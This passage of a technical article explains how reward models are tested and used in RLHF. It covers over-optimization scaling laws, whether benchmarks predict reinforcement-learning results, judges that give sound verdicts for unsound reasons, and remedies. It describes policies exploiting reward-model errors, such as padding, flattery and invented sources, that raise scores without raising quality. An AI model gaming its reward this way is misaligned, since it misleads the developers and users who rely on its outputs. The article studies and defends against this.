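$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

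The log ratio averaged over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, so maximizing the average of $R$ is the usual RLHF objective. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points. The penalty also makes the policy less likely to give only one kind of response.

Reinforcement learning needs accurate score gaps. It also needs reliable scores for responses that the starting policy would almost never write, and developers can't easily collect these responses in advance.

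### Early evidence

The 2020 summarization project showed that optimizing against a reward model helps, up to a point. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback over the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy got the top score on a seven-point scale for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. These results required a lot of compute, with reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy alone taking about 320 GPU-days.

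The team then took an earlier reward model and trained a series of policies against it with different KL penalties. Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Optimizing ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, produced a similar decline. With best-of-N, approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level for ROUGE than for the reward models, so the reward models were the better target despite their errors.

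In 2022 Anthropic tried a cheaper check than repeated human evaluation. It split its comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. It then trained a policy on scores from the first model and used the second only to grade the results. The two models' scores were similar early in training but diverged after about 150,000 samples, with the second model giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

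Divergence between two reward models trained on separate halves of the data is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that training is going well. Both halves came from the same pool of workers, so if those workers tended to prefer confident falsehoods, for example, both scores could rise together. Anthropic also had people compare policies from different points in training. The policies improved considerably, but the improvement didn't match the reward model's predictions.

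### The shape of over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of people because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against these smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

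With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it.

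For example, with the invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-N works best at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, where the gain is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. With 60,000 samples the gain is 1.16, so over 40 times as much computation produces a slightly worse response. The researchers chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they checked it on up to 60,000.

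The experiments also varied the components:

- **Reward model size.** Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and suffered less over-optimization.
- **Amount of data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.
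- **Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, partly because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.
- **Method.** Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, but it reached a higher peak. A KL limit that suits one method therefore tells developers little about the other.

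Random errors alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$. Among responses that score $g$ above average, the average true quality is higher by

$$g \cdot \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}.$$

If the score's error has the same variance as true quality, half of any gain in score is real. The score then overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better response on average. This error alone therefore doesn't explain why quality can fall as the score rises, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

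Because the gold standard was a reward model, the experiment couldn't measure the gap between labels and what people want. Human approval could peak earlier than the gold score did.

### Later tests

Over-optimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the responses. Win rates again rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

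Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality can't exceed

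$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Raising $K$ can help until $K$ reaches the logarithm. Beyond that, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting errors. With $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 14%.

The paper's simulations support this slow growth. But a plain logarithm fitted the main results almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. The researchers imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from a fixed policy, so they didn't test what happens when a policy learns to write new kinds of response.

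### Do benchmarks predict results?

Benchmark scores can be a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from the same 16 responses per prompt, on seven tests that included mathematics, code and factual questions. Scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated at 0.87 with the average result across the tests. They deliberately used a fairly weak policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. Stronger policies answered so many prompts correctly that the choice of reward model had less effect, so the correlation may be lower for those policies.

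The results of reinforcement learning were much harder to predict. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. The average was 54.1 before training. The table shows six of the reward models.

| Starting model for the reward model | Training comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
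| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine strong reward models built from Tülu, with training prompts similar to the policy's, scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark. The policies trained with them all finished with scores between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark was useful for identifying very poor reward models, but not for choosing among these nine, which all scored about 50 or higher.

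Of the 17 reward models, the one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark score and was the best at choosing among 16 responses, but it barely improved the policy. Reducing the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. Tülu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so even a difference in later training can matter. Reward models trained on unfamiliar prompts also did worse, but by less. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own starting model with a leading reward model's recipe instead of using the published reward model directly.

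The experiment doesn't show why a mismatch hurts. The table includes only the best checkpoint from each training run, so it would not show a decline later in training.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar check on their personalization benchmark, using six reward models and a very small policy. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the policy's results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. They describe this correlation as strong, and it was higher than for the two benchmarks they compared. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing each reward model on about 1,000 pairs gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy, but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

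### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

Generative reward models write out a judgment, which developers can also check. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average test score improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

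The difference showed up in their reasons. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge can correctly pick the sympathetic response but give the bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullets without becoming more sympathetic.

To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write or assemble a reference explanation for each label and check whether the reward model's reasons agreed with it. On pairs from HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. The next table shows how well two measures correlated with the policies' average results after reinforcement learning.

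| Benchmark | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These correlations are striking, but they come from only a few reward models, so one collapsed policy can change them a lot. The models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied by only about three points, which makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect. Gemini supplied both the reference reasons and the grades, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini.

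A training experiment provides more direct evidence. Lai and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter reward models, rewarding one for any correct verdict and the other only when its reasons were also sound. Policies trained with these reward models averaged 59.4 and 61.7 respectively, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7. Training on verdicts alone made the larger reward model more accurate on HelpSteer3 but raised its share of unsound reasons from 40% to 47%.

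This check doesn't work on a reward model that returns only a number. For those, developers can fall back on controlled edits.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Malik and colleagues point to a 2025 paper by Noam Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which found that the success of reinforcement learning depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses, as well as on accuracy. The policy gradient shows why. For one prompt,

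$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - \bar r) \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Each response influences the policy in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If all the scores are nearly equal, the gradient is close to zero and learning is slow, even when the ranking is perfect.

Suppose the policy gives the four explanations of the blue sky equally often, and two reward models score them as follows:

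| | A (clear) | B (equally good) | C (full of jargon) | D (false) | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Reward model 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 of 5 |

The last column leaves out the comparison of A and B because they should tie. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy under reward model 1 would give A or B only 55% of the time, up from 50%. The best policy under reward model 2 would almost always give A or B, even though that model ranks C and D in the wrong order. For best-of-N, reward model 1 would be at least as good as reward model 2.

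Multiplying reward model 1's scores by 100 would fix this example, so the spread matters only relative to $\beta$ and the other training settings. GRPO standardizes the scores, which removes much of the problem but also magnifies errors. A useful spread has to be large compared with the errors in the scores. It also has to appear among the scores of the current policy's responses, because a reward model can separate a strong model's responses from a weak one's and still give one policy's samples nearly identical scores.

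### Remedies

Fresh comparisons address the cause of the decline most directly, because they add the optimized policy's new kinds of response to the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by

$$b\,d \ln k.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, one stage gives a gain of 3.1 and four stages give 7.3. The four-stage figure is probably optimistic because it assumes that the constants stay the same in every stage, although labelers find good responses harder to tell apart. The formula also fails if the stages are very short. Still, Anthropic's comparison of old and mixed data, described earlier, supports the general idea.

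Combining several reward models can cancel errors that they don't share. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and each reward model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from a bias common to all of them. With one reward model, 50% of a gain in score reflects better quality. Averaging four raises this to 68%, and adding more can't raise it above 77%. A more cautious method uses the lowest score, so a response needs a high score from every reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help against over-optimization. A 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues is titled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." Training several reward models on the same labels can't remove a bias in those labels.

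A KL penalty limits over-optimization but does not improve the reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Either way, developers need an independent measure to decide when to stop training.

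Checkable rewards can protect the parts of a task that a program can verify, depending on how developers combine them with learned scores. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the learned score is added to it, a wrong answer with a learned score 2 points higher still gets the higher total. Developers can prevent this by using the learned score only to rank responses that pass the check. Checkable tests can also reveal side effects. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, training with the 8-billion-parameter reward model that had been rewarded only for correct verdicts lowered the policy's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems from 67.6% to 58.3%, while its scores for open-ended conversation rose.

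### A practical order of tests

Developers can start with tests that need few resources and run more demanding ones only if the reward model passes. The early tests apply to every use, while the later ones are for reinforcement learning.

1. **Test it on the current policy's responses.** Collect new human comparisons on prompts from the intended use, and check accuracy and calibration for each type of prompt. If the scores will filter data, also have people read examples just above and below the cutoff for several types of prompt.
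2. **Read the extremes.** Generate a few hundred responses to each of some typical prompts and read the highest-scoring ones. Invented sources, padding and flattery are easier to find there than in random pairs. Check whether the scores separate good responses from bad ones by more than they separate equally good ones.
3. **Run best-of-N with increasing N.** Have people compare the chosen responses with random ones for N = 4, 16, 64 and 256. With 400 comparisons at each size, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. If the score keeps rising but the human win rate levels off or falls, use a smaller N. If best-of-N is the intended use, testing can stop here.
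4. **Run a short round of reinforcement learning.** Use the real policy and training method, since a good best-of-N result doesn't guarantee success. Save checkpoints, and grade them with a reward model trained on separate comparisons and with checkable tests of other skills.
5. **Have people compare the checkpoints.** Hide which checkpoint wrote each response, and include labelers who didn't supply the training data. Choose the checkpoint with the best human results, even if a later one has a higher score. For long factual answers, give the labelers time and tools to check the claims.
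6. **Repeat the tests after each major change.** A new policy, a new group of users or a much longer training run can take responses outside the range where the earlier results apply.
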